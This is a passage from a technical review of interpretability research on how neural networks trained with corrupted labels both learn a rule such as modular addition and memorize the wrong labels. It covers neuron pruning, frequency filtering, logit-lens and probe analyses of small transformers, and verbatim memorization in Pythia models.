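### Removing memorization is not the same as rescuing a network

Doshi and colleagues report in their abstract that pruning the memorizing neurons lowers accuracy on corrupted data and improves it on uncorrupted data. In the coexistence network, the improvement can be a few points at most, because the unpruned network already scored near 100% on unseen pairs.

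Pruning could raise accuracy far more on the corrupted training pairs, scored against their true labels, because the intact network gets almost all of them wrong. The pruned network should get most of them right, since they are a random sample of all pairs and it answers the unseen ones correctly. But the pruning runs score the corrupted pairs against their wrong labels, and a drop in that score could also mean that the network gives some third answer. This is unlikely, because the full-inversion network has hardly any low-IPR neurons and does give the true labels.

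These experiments don't show whether pruning can help a network that has memorized its training set but fails on unseen pairs, because all the pruned networks came from the three outcomes in which accuracy on unseen pairs is high. Pruning might help a failing network if it had learned the rule and the memorized labels were interfering with the rule's effect on its output, but not if it had never learned the rule. Liu and Lu later used the IPR to prune ReLU networks, including ones whose accuracy on unseen pairs the noise had reduced, and got only a limited improvement.

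That result does not contradict the earlier one, because the activation, the loss and the number of training steps all differed. It does mean that the clean separation may not carry over to other setups. Doshi and colleagues also varied the activation, the loss and the arithmetic operation, but in those variations they recorded which outcome occurred at each noise rate and did not repeat the pruning.

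### The score presupposes a periodic rule

Ranking neurons by IPR relies on already knowing that modular addition has a solution in cosines. The same ranking fails on modular multiplication because the cosines there are functions of exponents, so the weights show no visible period when listed in the usual order 0, 1, 2 and so on.

For almost every frequency, a perfect multiplication neuron has an IPR of $1.5/(p-1)$, counting the frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ separately and setting the weight for the number 0 to zero. For $p=97$ this is about 0.016, while random weights score about 0.021. Pruning the neurons with the lowest IPR first could therefore remove those that implement the rule before it removes random ones. This fits Liu and Lu's finding that pruning by IPR brought no noticeable improvement on multiplication.

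Listing the weights by exponent would make the score work, but a researcher can do this only if they already know the rule. The method can therefore show where a network stores a known rule, but it can't find the memorizing neurons in a network trained on a task that nobody has solved.

Even on addition, a rising IPR does not prove that a network is learning the rule. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested whether the average IPR could give early warning of grokking. The alarm went off before grokking, but also in all five networks trained on random labels and all seven transformer runs that never grokked. Its threshold was three standard deviations above the early IPR, which may be a small rise. On that paper's scale, unstructured weights score 0.02 to 0.03 and a pure wave scores ½, so the false alarms do not undermine a distribution with two well-separated peaks. They do mean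 that a modest IPR is weak evidence of what a neuron does. The pruning runs measure behaviour directly, so they are much stronger evidence than the histograms.

Most later papers have used the IPR to track training on clean labels rather than to choose which neurons to remove. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) averages it over all neurons to follow a network's progress toward the rule. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses histograms of it to check that a network of 5,000 neurons, trained to add four numbers modulo 11, has become periodic. These uses support the link between high IPR and the rule, but they don't test the link between low IPR and wrong labels.

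### Transformers and three-layer networks

Doshi and colleagues' second hypothesis is that any network that generalizes on modular addition with corrupted labels uses its first layer to map the numbers onto periodic waves, and the rest of the network to do trigonometry on those waves. They trained one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks on the noisy task and computed the IPR of the input weights. As in the two-layer networks, stronger weight decay led to more generalization, less memorization and higher IPRs.

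They did not prune either architecture, so it is untested whether the low-IPR input weights there store wrong labels. Two complications make it unwise to assume that they do.

In a transformer, the input weights form an embedding, a list of 128 numbers for each input number. The IPR scores each of the 128 positions separately. But later layers use weighted mixtures of all the positions, so an embedding can contain clean waves even if no single position contains one. A position that mixes several waves would score low but still help the network apply the rule. The scores also depended on the transformer's design, rising with more attention heads and falling when the embedding was tied to the output weights.

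Doshi and colleagues found an exception in a three-layer network with BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's signal using the current batch of examples. The high-IPR neurons tended to appear near the output instead of the input. At a noise rate of 10%, this network both memorized the noise and generalized. A histogram of the input layer could miss the periodic weights if they can move to another layer.

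### What one memorizing neuron stores

A low IPR means only that a neuron's weights have no dominant frequency. No published work seems to show which pairs a single low-IPR neuron responds to, or how several such neurons combine to produce the answer 80 for the pair (60, 50).

The wrong labels outnumber the neurons, so each neuron must help store several. The steady decline of recall in the lowest-first run is consistent with two ways of storing them. Each label might depend on a handful of neurons and be lost when the last important one is deleted, or it might be spread over hundreds of neurons and lose a little of its margin with every deletion. Recall averaged over all corrupted pairs looks much the same in both cases, but individual labels would behave differently.

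*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) provides a method for checking this. For one training example at a time, the method removes the neurons that matter most to that example and counts how many must be removed before the network's prediction flips. It does not assume that the weights are periodic. On modular arithmetic, it would give a count for every corrupted pair and show which pairs share neurons.

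However, if these networks vary as much as Attri and Guth's image classifiers, an explanation of how one network stores the exceptions might not apply to another. The cosine solution is much the same across networks, apart from the choice of phases, but the neurons that store the exceptions may not follow a comparable formula.

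## Memorization inside the neurons that compute the rule

Pruning did not show whether the neurons that compute the rule also store wrong labels. To find out, Liu and Lu removed part of each neuron's weights in ReLU networks. They concluded that the rule and the wrong labels largely share neurons, at different frequencies.

The networks have between 17 and 4,097 hidden neurons. They were trained for 200,000 steps with cross-entropy loss and AdamW (weight decay 0.1), at noise rates of up to 80%. At 80% noise, with $p=113$ and half of the pairs in training, the training set contains the true answer for only about 1,280 of the 12,769 possible pairs and a wrong answer for about 5,110.

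### Frequency filtering

Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights: $u$ and $v$ for the two inputs and $w$ for the answers. Frequency filtering splits all three lists in the same way:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the output weights $w$.
2. Keep only that frequency in $w$, and keep the same frequency in $u$ and $v$, even if a different one is stronger there. This gives three plain cosines, $u^G$, $v^G$ and $w^G$.
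3. Subtract the cosines from the original lists. The residuals are $u^R$, $v^R$ and $w^R$.
4. After splitting every neuron, build one network from the cosines and another from the residuals. Both keep the constants that the original network adds to its logits.
5. Measure the accuracy of each network without any further training.

Filtering reduces a neuron from 339 weights to seven numbers (one frequency, three amplitudes and three phases), all computed from the trained weights without using labels. Liu and Lu's formal definition assumes that a single entry of the Fourier transform is the largest. But for real weights, the entries for $k$ and $p-k$ always have equal magnitude, so the filter has to keep both, or half of the wave would stay in the residual.

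The cosine network is almost perfectly accurate on unseen pairs, even when the original network was trained with 80% label noise and did badly on those pairs. The residual network still reproduces most of the wrong labels but performs poorly on unseen pairs. The original networks had therefore learned the rule, but memorization outweighed it in their output. The default settings use a single random seed, but the pattern repeats across many widths and noise rates.

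Filtering also works on modular subtraction. It even improves networks trained on clean labels, especially large ones, so some of what it removes is unrelated to wrong labels.

Two measurements help explain why the filtered network works. In networks with at least 513 neurons, each of the 56 possible frequencies survives in at least one neuron, so the filtered network has every wave that the cosine solution uses. The phases still roughly follow the sum rule, though less closely as the noise rate rises.

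Liu and Lu point out that the two networks do not add up to the original, because the activation mixes the frequencies. If $z^G$ and $z^R$ are the two parts of the number that enters the activation, a squaring neuron contributes

$$(w^G+w^R)(z^G+z^R)^2$$

Four of the six terms in the expansion, such as $2w^Gz^Gz^R$, appear in neither network. ReLU has no such expansion, because the sum of the two parts determines whether the neuron is active. The accuracies therefore measure how well each new network performs, not how much each part contributed to the original.

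### Filtering alone does not locate the wrong labels

The residual network does not establish that the wrong labels are stored in the same neurons as the rule, because filtering would give much the same result if they were stored in separate neurons.

In a neuron that only memorizes and whose weights look random, the strongest of the 56 frequencies in the output weights holds about 8% of their power, and the same frequency holds about 2% of the power in each input list. Since amplitude is the square root of power, the filtered neuron keeps about 29% of its output amplitude and 13% of its input amplitude. The product is about 4%, so filtering almost switches the neuron off, while the residual keeps about 95% of the neuron's effect. Filtering would thus remove the memorization from the filtered network and leave it in the residual network, wherever it was stored.

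Telling the two cases apart requires comparing filtering with deleting whole neurons in the same networks. If separate neurons memorized the wrong labels, deleting those neurons should work about as well as filtering.

### Selecting neurons instead of frequencies

Liu and Lu made this comparison with an algorithm that ranks all neurons by a score and picks two groups. For the rule, it tries the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, and keeps the group that is most accurate on the validation pairs. For memorization, it starts from the bottom of the ranking and adds neurons until the group recalls a set share of the wrong labels.

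One of the scores is the IPR, computed here from the output weights alone. The other, which they call neuron strength, does not assume that the rule is periodic:

$$\text{Str}=\max|w|\;\cdot\;\phi\left(\max|u|+\max|v|\right)$$

A neuron's strength is an upper limit on how much it can change any logit. On addition and subtraction, neurons with a high IPR also tend to be strong, and selecting neurons by either score works about equally well. On multiplication, where the IPR helps little, selecting by strength still significantly improves accuracy on unseen pairs.

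Selection helps most when there is little noise. Even then, it helps much less than filtering the whole network, even though selection, unlike filtering, can use the true answers for the validation pairs to choose the best cut-off. Poor ranking could explain a weak result, but this is less likely when two different scores give similar results.

Liu and Lu also filtered the group of neurons selected for the rule. This raised accuracy further, but it stayed well below that of the filtered full network, so the neurons left out of the group must have helped compute the rule. If they had only memorized, filtering would have turned them into weak waves with unrelated phases, and adding them to the filtered group would have slightly lowered its accuracy. This is the paper's best evidence that single neurons both memorize and compute the rule.

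Mixed neurons are compatible with their finding that the two selected groups have no neurons in common in sufficiently wide networks, even though it seems to be evidence against them. The lack of overlap only requires strong neurons to contribute more to the rule and weak ones to contribute more to memorization. If strong neurons held most of the rule and a few wrong labels, and weak neurons held most of the wrong labels and a little of the rule, the algorithm could still find two separate groups that each did one job well.

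Like ranking by IPR, filtering requires prior knowledge of the task, as Liu and Lu acknowledge. Wang and colleagues partly address this by deriving the natural set of patterns from the statistics of the task. For addition, these are the usual waves. For XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, they are Hadamard patterns, which are lists of +1s and −1s, and networks trained on XOR did develop such weights. This could extend filtering to other operations, but only when the rule is known, because the derivation starts from it.

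### Swapping the activation function

Liu and Lu also replaced the activation after training, without changing the weights. They used either squaring or reverse ReLU, which turns $x$ into $\max(-x,0)$. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, while recall of the wrong labels fell.

The algebra behind the second swap says something about where part of the memorization is. Since $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)=x$, the original network and the swapped one differ by exactly

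$$W(Ue_m+Ve_n)$$

Like any network without an activation function, this sum can't compute modular addition, but it can help store exceptions. For example, a network could push the pair (60, 50) toward the wrong label 80 by raising the logit of 80 for every pair that begins with 60 and again for every pair that ends with 50. Only (60, 50) gets both increases, and other parts of the network can correct the side effects on the remaining training pairs. The wrong labels that the swap erases must have depended on this sum.

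A squaring network has no linear term, since $x^2$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$. Liu and Lu suggest that this symmetry limits how squaring networks absorb noise, and that it may explain why their accuracy on unseen pairs stops improving beyond a certain width. They extend the explanation to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose accuracy levels off in a similar way. The extension doesn't work as stated, because GELU contains exactly the same linear term as ReLU. The explanation remains plausible for squaring networks, and it gives one reason why they might store wrong labels in a different place.

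### Filtering a transformer

Liu and Lu tried a simpler version of the filter on a transformer trained on noisy modular addition. They kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the unembedding, the table of weights that turns the network's final internal values into logits.

| | Clean training pairs | Corrupted pairs, against wrong label | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
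| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

The separation is much less complete than in the two-layer networks. The filtered network still reproduces more than a third of the wrong labels. Its accuracy is also about ten points higher on clean training pairs than on unseen ones, so it probably still relies on memorization for some of the clean pairs. Keeping 20 frequencies in one table is a less precise filter than keeping one frequency in every neuron. Liu and Lu call the result preliminary, and it gives little evidence about where in a transformer the wrong labels are stored.

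### Rebuilding a network from its waves

A more drastic test discards everything except the frequencies and phases. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) applies this test to ReLU networks of 256 neurons, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97 with cross-entropy loss, a weight decay of 1 and noise rates from 0% to 30%. The results are averages over 15 random seeds.

The input weights of these networks are close to square waves, with most weights near one of two values, one positive and one negative. With ReLU, this makes each neuron nearly an on-off switch that is active only when both looked-up weights are positive. This happens for about a quarter of all pairs, and the neuron's output weights favour the sums that are most common among those pairs.

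A square wave consists of a main wave and weaker waves at three times, five times and seven times the main frequency, and so on. In Swaroop's wider networks, the wave at three times the main frequency has about 0.22 of the main wave's strength, compared with 0.33 in a perfect square wave. Frequency filtering would put these weaker waves in the residual even though they belong to the rule, so a weak frequency in a ReLU neuron is not necessarily a trace of memorization.

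Swaroop rebuilt networks using one frequency and three phases from each neuron. The new input weights were perfect square waves, the output weights were cosines, all amplitudes were 1, and all constants were 0. Swaroop rebuilt both the fully trained networks and early copies saved when each network first reached 99% accuracy on its training labels.

| Noise rate | Trained network, unseen pairs | Rebuilt from the trained network | Rebuilt from the early copy |
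|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

The early copies themselves scored no more than 0.1% on unseen pairs.

These scores are oddly low, since guessing would give about 1%. A likely reason is that every answer occurs only once for each first number and once for each second number. About 58 training pairs share a number with any unseen pair, and if their labels are clean, none of them has the right answer for it. A network that guesses from similar training pairs will therefore avoid the right answer. This would also explain why the early copies do slightly better with more noise, because a random label on a training pair is sometimes the right answer for an unseen pair that shares a number with it. A score of 0.40% is thus a sign that memorization is actively interfering, and it doesn't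 show that the rule is missing.

### Whether the rebuilding supplies the rule

The rule behind the 95.8% may have come from Swaroop rather than from the network. The rebuilding imposes the wave shapes, the equal amplitudes and a single frequency for all three lists of each neuron, which is a large part of the solution. Like Gromov, Swaroop also built a working network without training it, using random phases that obey the sum rule. It reached 98.5% with 256 neurons, and Swaroop proved that such networks become perfectly accurate as they get wider.

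The procedure does not impose the relation between the phases. When Swaroop applied it to random weights, the resulting network scored about 1/97, no better than guessing. Networks trained with tanh, an S-shaped activation, scored 99.6% on unseen pairs and had clearly periodic neurons, but their phases obeyed the sum rule only up to half a turn, and the rebuilt versions scored about 1%. So the procedure does not turn every periodic network into a working one. A stricter control would be to rebuild a network trained entirely on random labels, since it would have gone through training with no rule to learn.

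The score therefore mainly measures how well the trained phases obey the sum rule. An error in a neuron's phases multiplies its average contribution to the right answer by the cosine of the error, while its random contribution to the other answers stays about the same. Comparing 95.8% with the scores of Swaroop's hand-built networks of different widths suggests that the cosine averages about 0.9 in the networks trained with 30% noise, so their phases are nearly right even though the networks almost never give the right answer.

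The early copies are harder to interpret. In the clean ones, no neuron was clearly periodic by Swaroop's measure, and the three lists had the same strongest frequency in only 16% of neurons. Yet the rebuilt early copies scored 85%. If the phases of the other 84% of neurons were random, the rebuilt network should do no better than a hand-built one with about seven neurons, and Swaroop's hand-built networks scored only 7% even with 16 neurons.

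The most likely explanation is that many neurons already contain three aligned waves at one frequency, even though that frequency is not yet the strongest in all three lists. This explanation works only if the procedure reads all three phases at the same frequency, but Swaroop's description suggests that it reads each phase at its own list's peak. Early alignment is plausible because Wang and colleagues found that each frequency grows almost independently while the weights are small, and that its phases approach the sum rule as it grows.

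If so, the rebuilding amplifies a weak signal. The strongest frequency in a typical early neuron holds only about a tenth of the power in its input weights, but the rebuilding makes it the main wave in every list. When Swaroop kept the learned amplitudes and constants instead of making them uniform, the early copies lost 20 to 30 points in most cases, while the fully trained networks lost less than one point.

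Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network has already encoded. That is fair if "encoded" means that the phases can be recovered from the weights, but early in training the network does not yet have a working rule hidden by memorization. The evidence for such a hidden rule is stronger in trained networks, and Liu and Lu's filtering adds to it because it keeps the learned amplitudes.

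### How far this conflicts with the pruning result

Liu and Lu report mixed neurons, whereas Doshi and colleagues found separate groups by pruning. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies used mostly different settings.

| | Doshi and colleagues (pruning) | Liu and Lu | Swaroop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | squaring | mainly ReLU | ReLU |
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |
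| Training share | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Noise rate | 35% | up to 80% | up to 30% |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 200,000 | up to 500,000 |
| Unseen accuracy before the intervention | near 100% | low at heavy noise | 0.40% at 30% noise |

Starting accuracy probably has the largest effect on how the results look. The coexistence network already follows the rule on unseen pairs, so pruning only has to leave the rule intact. In a failing network, the intervention has to remove enough memorization for the network's answers to follow the rule. A few wrong labels memorized inside the rule neurons would therefore go unnoticed in the coexistence network, but they could make the intervention fail in the other.

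The number of wrong labels per neuron does not explain the difference. It was about 3.3 in both the pruned network and Swaroop's networks at 30% noise, but only about 1.2 in Liu and Lu's widest networks, even at 80% noise. The amount of correct data supporting the rule does differ. Doshi and colleagues' network was trained on the true answer for about a third of all possible pairs, Swaroop's for about a fifth, and Liu and Lu's, at 80% noise, for a tenth.

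With clean labels, the neurons in Swaroop's networks fall into a large periodic group and a small irregular one. As noise increases, neurons with intermediate scores fill the gap. We would expect this if single neurons both computed the rule and memorized wrong labels, although some of these neurons could also be rule neurons that have not finished forming. Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, found two clear peaks at 35% noise.

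The choice of loss alone probably does not force the same neurons to both compute the rule and memorize wrong labels. Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy with GELU and 10% label noise, and found that the clean examples drove almost all the growth of the 100 most periodic neurons. However, by choosing the most periodic neurons, they also chose those least likely to do both.

Liu and Lu applied both neuron selection and filtering to the same ReLU networks, with the same loss and noise, and filtering clearly worked better. They also filtered squaring networks, which raised accuracy above its usual ceiling. But filtering would do that even if separate neurons memorized the wrong labels, and Liu and Lu don't report neuron selection on those networks for comparison. No published study seems to change only the activation or only the loss and then apply both methods.

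The most direct test would be to take Doshi and colleagues' coexistence network, delete the low-IPR neurons, and remove the main frequency from each remaining neuron. If the residual still recalled wrong labels, the rule neurons would also be storing them, and the separation in the pruning runs would be only partial. If it recalled none, squaring networks would keep the rule and the memorized labels in separate neurons, and the mixing would depend on the activation or on other training conditions.

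## Transformers that compute the right answer and then replace it

The remaining possibility is that a late stage of the network overrides a finished answer. This requires more than two layers. In *Reason to Rote*, Yupei Du and colleagues looked for it in small transformers trained on two reasoning tasks with a few corrupted labels.

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which here are digits, symbols, words and names. It keeps a list of numbers for each token (256 in these networks), and every layer adds to the numbers in each list. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and then a block of hidden neurons, the MLP, processes each list separately. The network computes its answer from the list for the last token of the question.

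### Four-digit sums and invented people

The first task is to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999, such as 1234 + 4321. Each digit is a token. The network has four layers and trains on 40,000 sums, with another 10,000 held out. A corrupted answer is a random number between 2000 and 9999 that differs from the true sum in every digit, so the network can't get any of its digits right by adding.

The second task consists of questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text states each single fact in five wordings. Two of these facts are that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To reach the answer, Helen, by reasoning, the network has to identify Drew, who does not appear in the question. Combining 20 starting people, 20 first relations and 20 second relations gives 8,000 questions, and the network trains on 6,400 of them. It has eight layers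 because four-layer networks were too weak. One four-layer network reached only 68% accuracy on unseen questions at 10% noise.

Du and colleagues tried noise rates of 2%, 5% and 10% on addition, and 5% and 10% on the two-hop questions. The results were similar across rates, so they focused on 5%, or 2,000 corrupted sums and 320 corrupted questions. The trained networks recalled nearly all of the wrong labels and answered nearly all unseen examples correctly, so these are cases of coexistence.

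Most of the analysis covers only the first token of the answer, which in the addition task is the thousands digit. When the researchers appended the true thousands digit to a corrupted sum, the network produced the remaining correct digits almost perfectly, even though it had never been trained on the true answer to that sum. The network therefore seems to select the wrong label at the first digit, and the later digits depend on that choice.

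### Reading answers from the middle layers

The lists have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply the network's final step to an earlier layer and see which answer has the highest logit there. This method, the logit lens, needs no training. On corrupted sums it gave the following results, with the layers numbered from 0 to 3:

| Layer | True thousands digit | Wrong thousands digit |
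|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 50% | about 10% |
| 3 (last) | about 0% | about 100% |

Guessing can't explain the 50%, because even the most common thousands digit is right for only 22% of sums. But the 10% for the wrong digit is close to what guessing would produce, so there is little sign of the wrong label before the last layer.

However, layer 2 may not contain the finished answer. In 3536 + 4028, the thousands digits add to 7, and the sum starts with 7 or 8 depending on whether the remaining digits produce a carry. A carry occurs in about half of all sums, so a layer that had added only the thousands digits would also score about 50%. Du and colleagues prefer the logit lens here partly because a linear classifier could reach 50% this way, but the logit lens would give the same score if the network itself had added only the thousands digits. The result is good evidence that the network starts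 the true calculation on corrupted sums, but weaker evidence that it completes it.

For the two-hop questions, the evidence comes from linear probes, which are separate linear classifiers trained to predict an answer from the numbers in one layer. Each probe was trained on 80% of the examples in each group and tested on the rest. The layer 5 probe recovered the true answer for over 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% expected by chance. The test set must have been small, since 20% of 320 questions is 64, but chance would give about 3 correct answers out of 64 instead of 19 or more. The probe also had only 256 examples to learn 20 possible answers from, so it may well underestimate how much of the true answer was there.

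In both tasks, the wrong label became readable at a later layer than true answers did on unseen examples. On the two-hop questions, the wrong label began to appear at layer 4, and true answers to unseen questions at layer 2.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, on the noisy sums. They started from random weights, so the model had no earlier knowledge of arithmetic. The logit lens again showed the true answer in early layers and the wrong label in later ones.

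These readings are evidence against the idea that the network recognizes a corrupted example at once and skips the calculation. They don't show that the network uses the true answer to recall the wrong one, because a network can contain an answer that it doesn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes such a case without label noise, where a probe on the last layer found the correct value in 74% of the trials that the model got wrong. Finding out what recall depends on requires changing something inside the network.

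### Overlapping circuits

The first such test treats the network as a graph, in which the nodes are heads and MLPs and each edge carries information from one node to another. To measure how much an edge matters, a researcher can replace what it carries with the value from a different question and check how far the answer's logit falls. Repeating this for every edge would be slow, so Du and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, a method called edge attribution patching. They then built the circuit by keeping the most important edges until these reproduced between 90% and 99% of the effect on the logit.

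The researchers extracted one circuit that produces true answers on unseen examples and another that produces the wrong labels on corrupted ones. The two overlapped heavily, and the first was often a subset of the second. They conclude that memorization builds on the mechanism that computes the rule.

The overlap is weak evidence for this. Both jobs require the network to read the same digits or names and bring them to the last token, so the circuits would share many edges even if everything after that were separate. The memorization circuit for sums also includes a very large share of all edges. A circuit with 80% of the edges would contain about 80% of any randomly chosen set, so the overlap is evidence only if it is larger than chance would produce for circuits of those sizes.

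### Erasing the intermediate person

The two-hop task allows a sharper test because only reasoning requires identifying the intermediate person. A network could memorize a wrong name for "crush, mentor, Adam" without computing that Adam's mentor is Drew.

The researchers trained a probe to identify the intermediate person from a layer's numbers, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this with a new probe each time until accuracy fell below 10%, which took at most three rounds. They then replaced the layer's original numbers with the altered ones, a technique called activation patching, let the network finish, and measured the average probability it gave to the answer.

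The erasure substantially lowered the probability of the wrong labels, most of all at layer 2. It lowered the probability of true answers on unseen questions even more. So the network uses the intermediate person to recall a wrong label, although it could have recalled the label without that step.

The controls leave some doubt about the size of the effect. Du and colleagues compared it with removing either one random direction or the direction of the average intermediate person. A probe that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 20 directions, so three rounds could remove as many as 60 of the 256. Removing that many might damage recall regardless of what they encoded. A fairer control would remove an equal number of random directions.

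The network also can't identify a corrupted question from the intermediate person alone. With 20 first people and 20 first relations, there are on average 20 ways to arrive at Drew, so about 20 questions combine Drew with the same second relation. About 16 of these are in the training set, and nearly all of those have the true label. To answer only one of them wrongly, the network has to combine Drew with something from the original question.

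### A look-up table or distributed storage

This fits a more general claim in the same work. A network could store wrong labels like entries in a look-up table, where the full input is the key and recall fails if any part of it is missing. Alternatively, each part of the input could add some support for the wrong label, so losing one part would only weaken recall.

To distinguish the two, the researchers disabled important attention heads by forcing each token to attend only to itself. They measured the damage by how much of the answer's logit remained.

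| Task | What the disabled heads read | Damage to the rule | Damage to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Thousands digits | Severe | Smaller |
| Addition | Hundreds digits | Mild | Similar to the row above |
| Two-hop | First person | Substantial | Milder |
| Two-hop | First relation | Substantial | Milder |
| Two-hop | Second relation | Substantial | Milder |

For the thousands digit of a sum, the rule depends mostly on the thousands digits of the two numbers, whereas the wrong label depends about equally on their thousands and hundreds digits. Du and colleagues take this as evidence for distributed storage.

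The addition result is less surprising than it looks, because a problem with two four-digit numbers has more digits than are needed to identify it. Suppose a network loses both thousands digits. The other six digits have a million possible combinations, and there are only 40,000 training problems, so about 96% of the corrupted problems would still differ from every other training problem. A look-up table keyed on only some of the digits could also work without the thousands digits. The experiment does rule out a table that needs every digit.

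In the two-hop questions, by contrast, about 16 training questions look identical if the first person or either relation is missing. A network that completely lost any one of these inputs could not recall the wrong label, so the mild decline in recall suggests that the information still reaches the answer by other routes. In modular addition, even more training examples, about 48 pairs, look identical without one of the two numbers. A two-layer network could therefore spread a wrong label over many neurons, but it could not recall the label from one number alone.

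### One neuron before and after memorization

The most concrete evidence comes from individual neurons. These networks first learn the rule and answer even the corrupted examples correctly. They memorize the wrong labels only later, so the researchers could compare the finished network with a copy saved at training step 1,000, when it still gave the true thousands digit for almost all corrupted sums.

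To find the neuron that mattered most for a given corrupted sum, they replaced the activation of one MLP neuron at a time in the finished network with its value from the early copy, and measured how much support the wrong label lost. They then mapped what that neuron responds to by running 200,000 random sums that were not in the training set.

One example is 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but has the corrupted label 6108. In the early copy, the most influential neuron is strongly active for sums in two clearly bounded bands, 2,000 to 4,000 and 7,000 to 9,000. Since 7564 lies in the second band, the neuron is active on this sum, with a value of 2.07. In the finished network, the neuron has much the same bands, with more noise, but its activation on this sum has dropped to 0.18.

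Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic. A heuristic here is a rough pattern, such as "the sum is between 7,000 and 9,000", and transformers can do arithmetic by combining many of them. To memorize an exception, the network keeps the pattern but changes the neuron's response at one point. Four other corrupted sums gave similar results.

In the earlier notation for two-layer networks, $h$ is the part of the output that departs from the rule, and this neuron's effect is the half of $h$ that lowers the true answer's score. Other neurons presumably raise the score of the 6. Lowering one answer's score does not by itself make the network less confident, because the network then outputs another answer.

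This does not explain why the neuron's activation drops for this particular sum. A neuron that is active across a band of 2,000 possible totals can drop at just one pair of numbers only if something in its input marks that pair. The mark could come from changes in earlier layers, in the neuron's own input weights, or in both. The experiment compares activations and does not separate these causes, so it shows where the exception takes effect but not where the network stores the information that 3536 + 4028 is an exception.

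### Patching whole layers

Next, the researchers replaced the activations of a whole MLP layer in the finished network with those of the early copy, without changing any weights. This sharply reduced support for the wrong labels and hardly affected the true answers on unseen sums. Accuracy on those sums, already close to 100%, returned to 100%.

The control used activations from a randomly chosen corrupted sum instead. In the lower layers, even this did little damage to either the rule or recall, so the neurons that matter most are in the higher layers.

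Patching shows that the wrong labels reach the output through the activations of the higher MLPs, and that the later parts of the network can still turn the old activations into true answers. Training on the exceptions has therefore changed little about how the network reads out the rule. But the patched-in activations come from a network that has not memorized anything, so they would be free of the wrong labels even if the responsible changes had occurred in an earlier layer and these neurons only passed on their effects. The result is consistent with outlier heuristics but does not rule out other explanations.

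The reported scores measure only support for the wrong labels and performance on unseen sums. As with the pruning runs, they do not show whether the model recovers the true answers for the corrupted examples.

### How much memorization depends on the rule

The claim that memorization builds on the rule could mean only that both use the same parts of the network to read the input. The overlapping circuits support this weaker claim, which would be expected anyway.

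It could also mean that the network uses intermediate results to recognize corrupted examples. The experiment that erased the intermediate person supports this for the two-hop task, subject to the doubt about the controls. No equally direct test exists for addition.

These networks compute the true answer before the wrong one, but experiments that disabled attention heads suggest that they don't need the finished true answer to produce the wrong label. Disabling the heads that read the thousands digits damaged the rule severely, but damaged recall of the wrong labels much less. In the two-hop task, recall also suffered less than the rule when any of the important heads were disabled. If the wrong label depended on a completed true answer, recall should have failed along with the rule.

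The low noise rate may make the network more likely to reuse the rule. With 5% noise, a network that computes the true answer and then adjusts it can leave the answer alone on 95% of its training examples. With 80% noise, as in some of Liu and Lu's experiments, it would have to override the rule on 80% of them. Du and colleagues say they deliberately studied low rates and expect generalization to collapse eventually as noise increases. Nobody seems to have checked whether the true answer can still be read from the middle layers as that happens.

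Network size could also matter, because the main experiments use the smallest networks that could both generalize and memorize, and a small network might have to use the same parts for both. By a rough count, though, storage space was not scarce. It takes about 36,000 bits to specify which 2,000 of the 40,000 sums are wrong and what their wrong answers are. A transformer of this size built to the usual proportions has around 3 million weights, so this comes to about a hundredth of a bit per weight, a tenth of the figure for Doshi and colleagues' two-layer networks.

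The bit count alone doesn't determine whether a network can memorize the corrupted sums. A network with eight layers and lists of 128 numbers failed to memorize them all, even though it has about half as many weights, which should still be far more than enough. Du and colleagues conclude that wider networks memorize better. They saw similar trends in networks wider and deeper than the main ones, but for the half-billion-weight model they report only the layer readings, not the experiments that test what recall depends on.

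### Verbatim memorization in language models

Language models that reproduce passages of their training text word for word raise a related question. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied this in Pythia, a family of openly available models. They continued training two copies of a partly trained model on the same text, but one copy also saw some new passages many times. The two copies therefore differed almost only in what they had memorized.

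Huang and colleagues transferred internal values from the copy that had memorized the passages to the one that had not. Some transfers made the second copy produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but not whole passages. The researchers then transferred only the input to a head or MLP, which the second copy processed with its own weights. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked, so recall relied largely on components that the model had acquired from general language training. In a few early layers, only about 30% of them still worked, and the researchers suspect that those layers store some of the memorized information.

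This agrees with the two-hop results, but reuse is less significant here because an ordinary passage mostly follows the regularities of the language. A model that has learned those regularities can already predict part of the passage. Even the copy that never saw the passages could predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens. A corrupted label contradicts the rule, so learning the rule doesn't help a model predict it. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is a passage with its tokens in random order, and the models generally memorized shorter stretches of those.

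Huang and colleagues also found that memorized text is hard to remove. They tested methods that train or prune a model until it no longer completes a passage, and then tried variations of the prompt. For two of the methods, the share of passages they could extract in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the variations. Pruning neurons worked better, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text. If corrupted labels in large models are spread out in the same way, deleting a few neurons is unlikely to remove them cleanly.

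### Evidence from 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the experiments of Du and colleagues on corrupted labels. Liu and Lu came closest by training a transformer on noisy modular addition, but they filtered the frequencies in its output table and did not look for the true answer in earlier layers.

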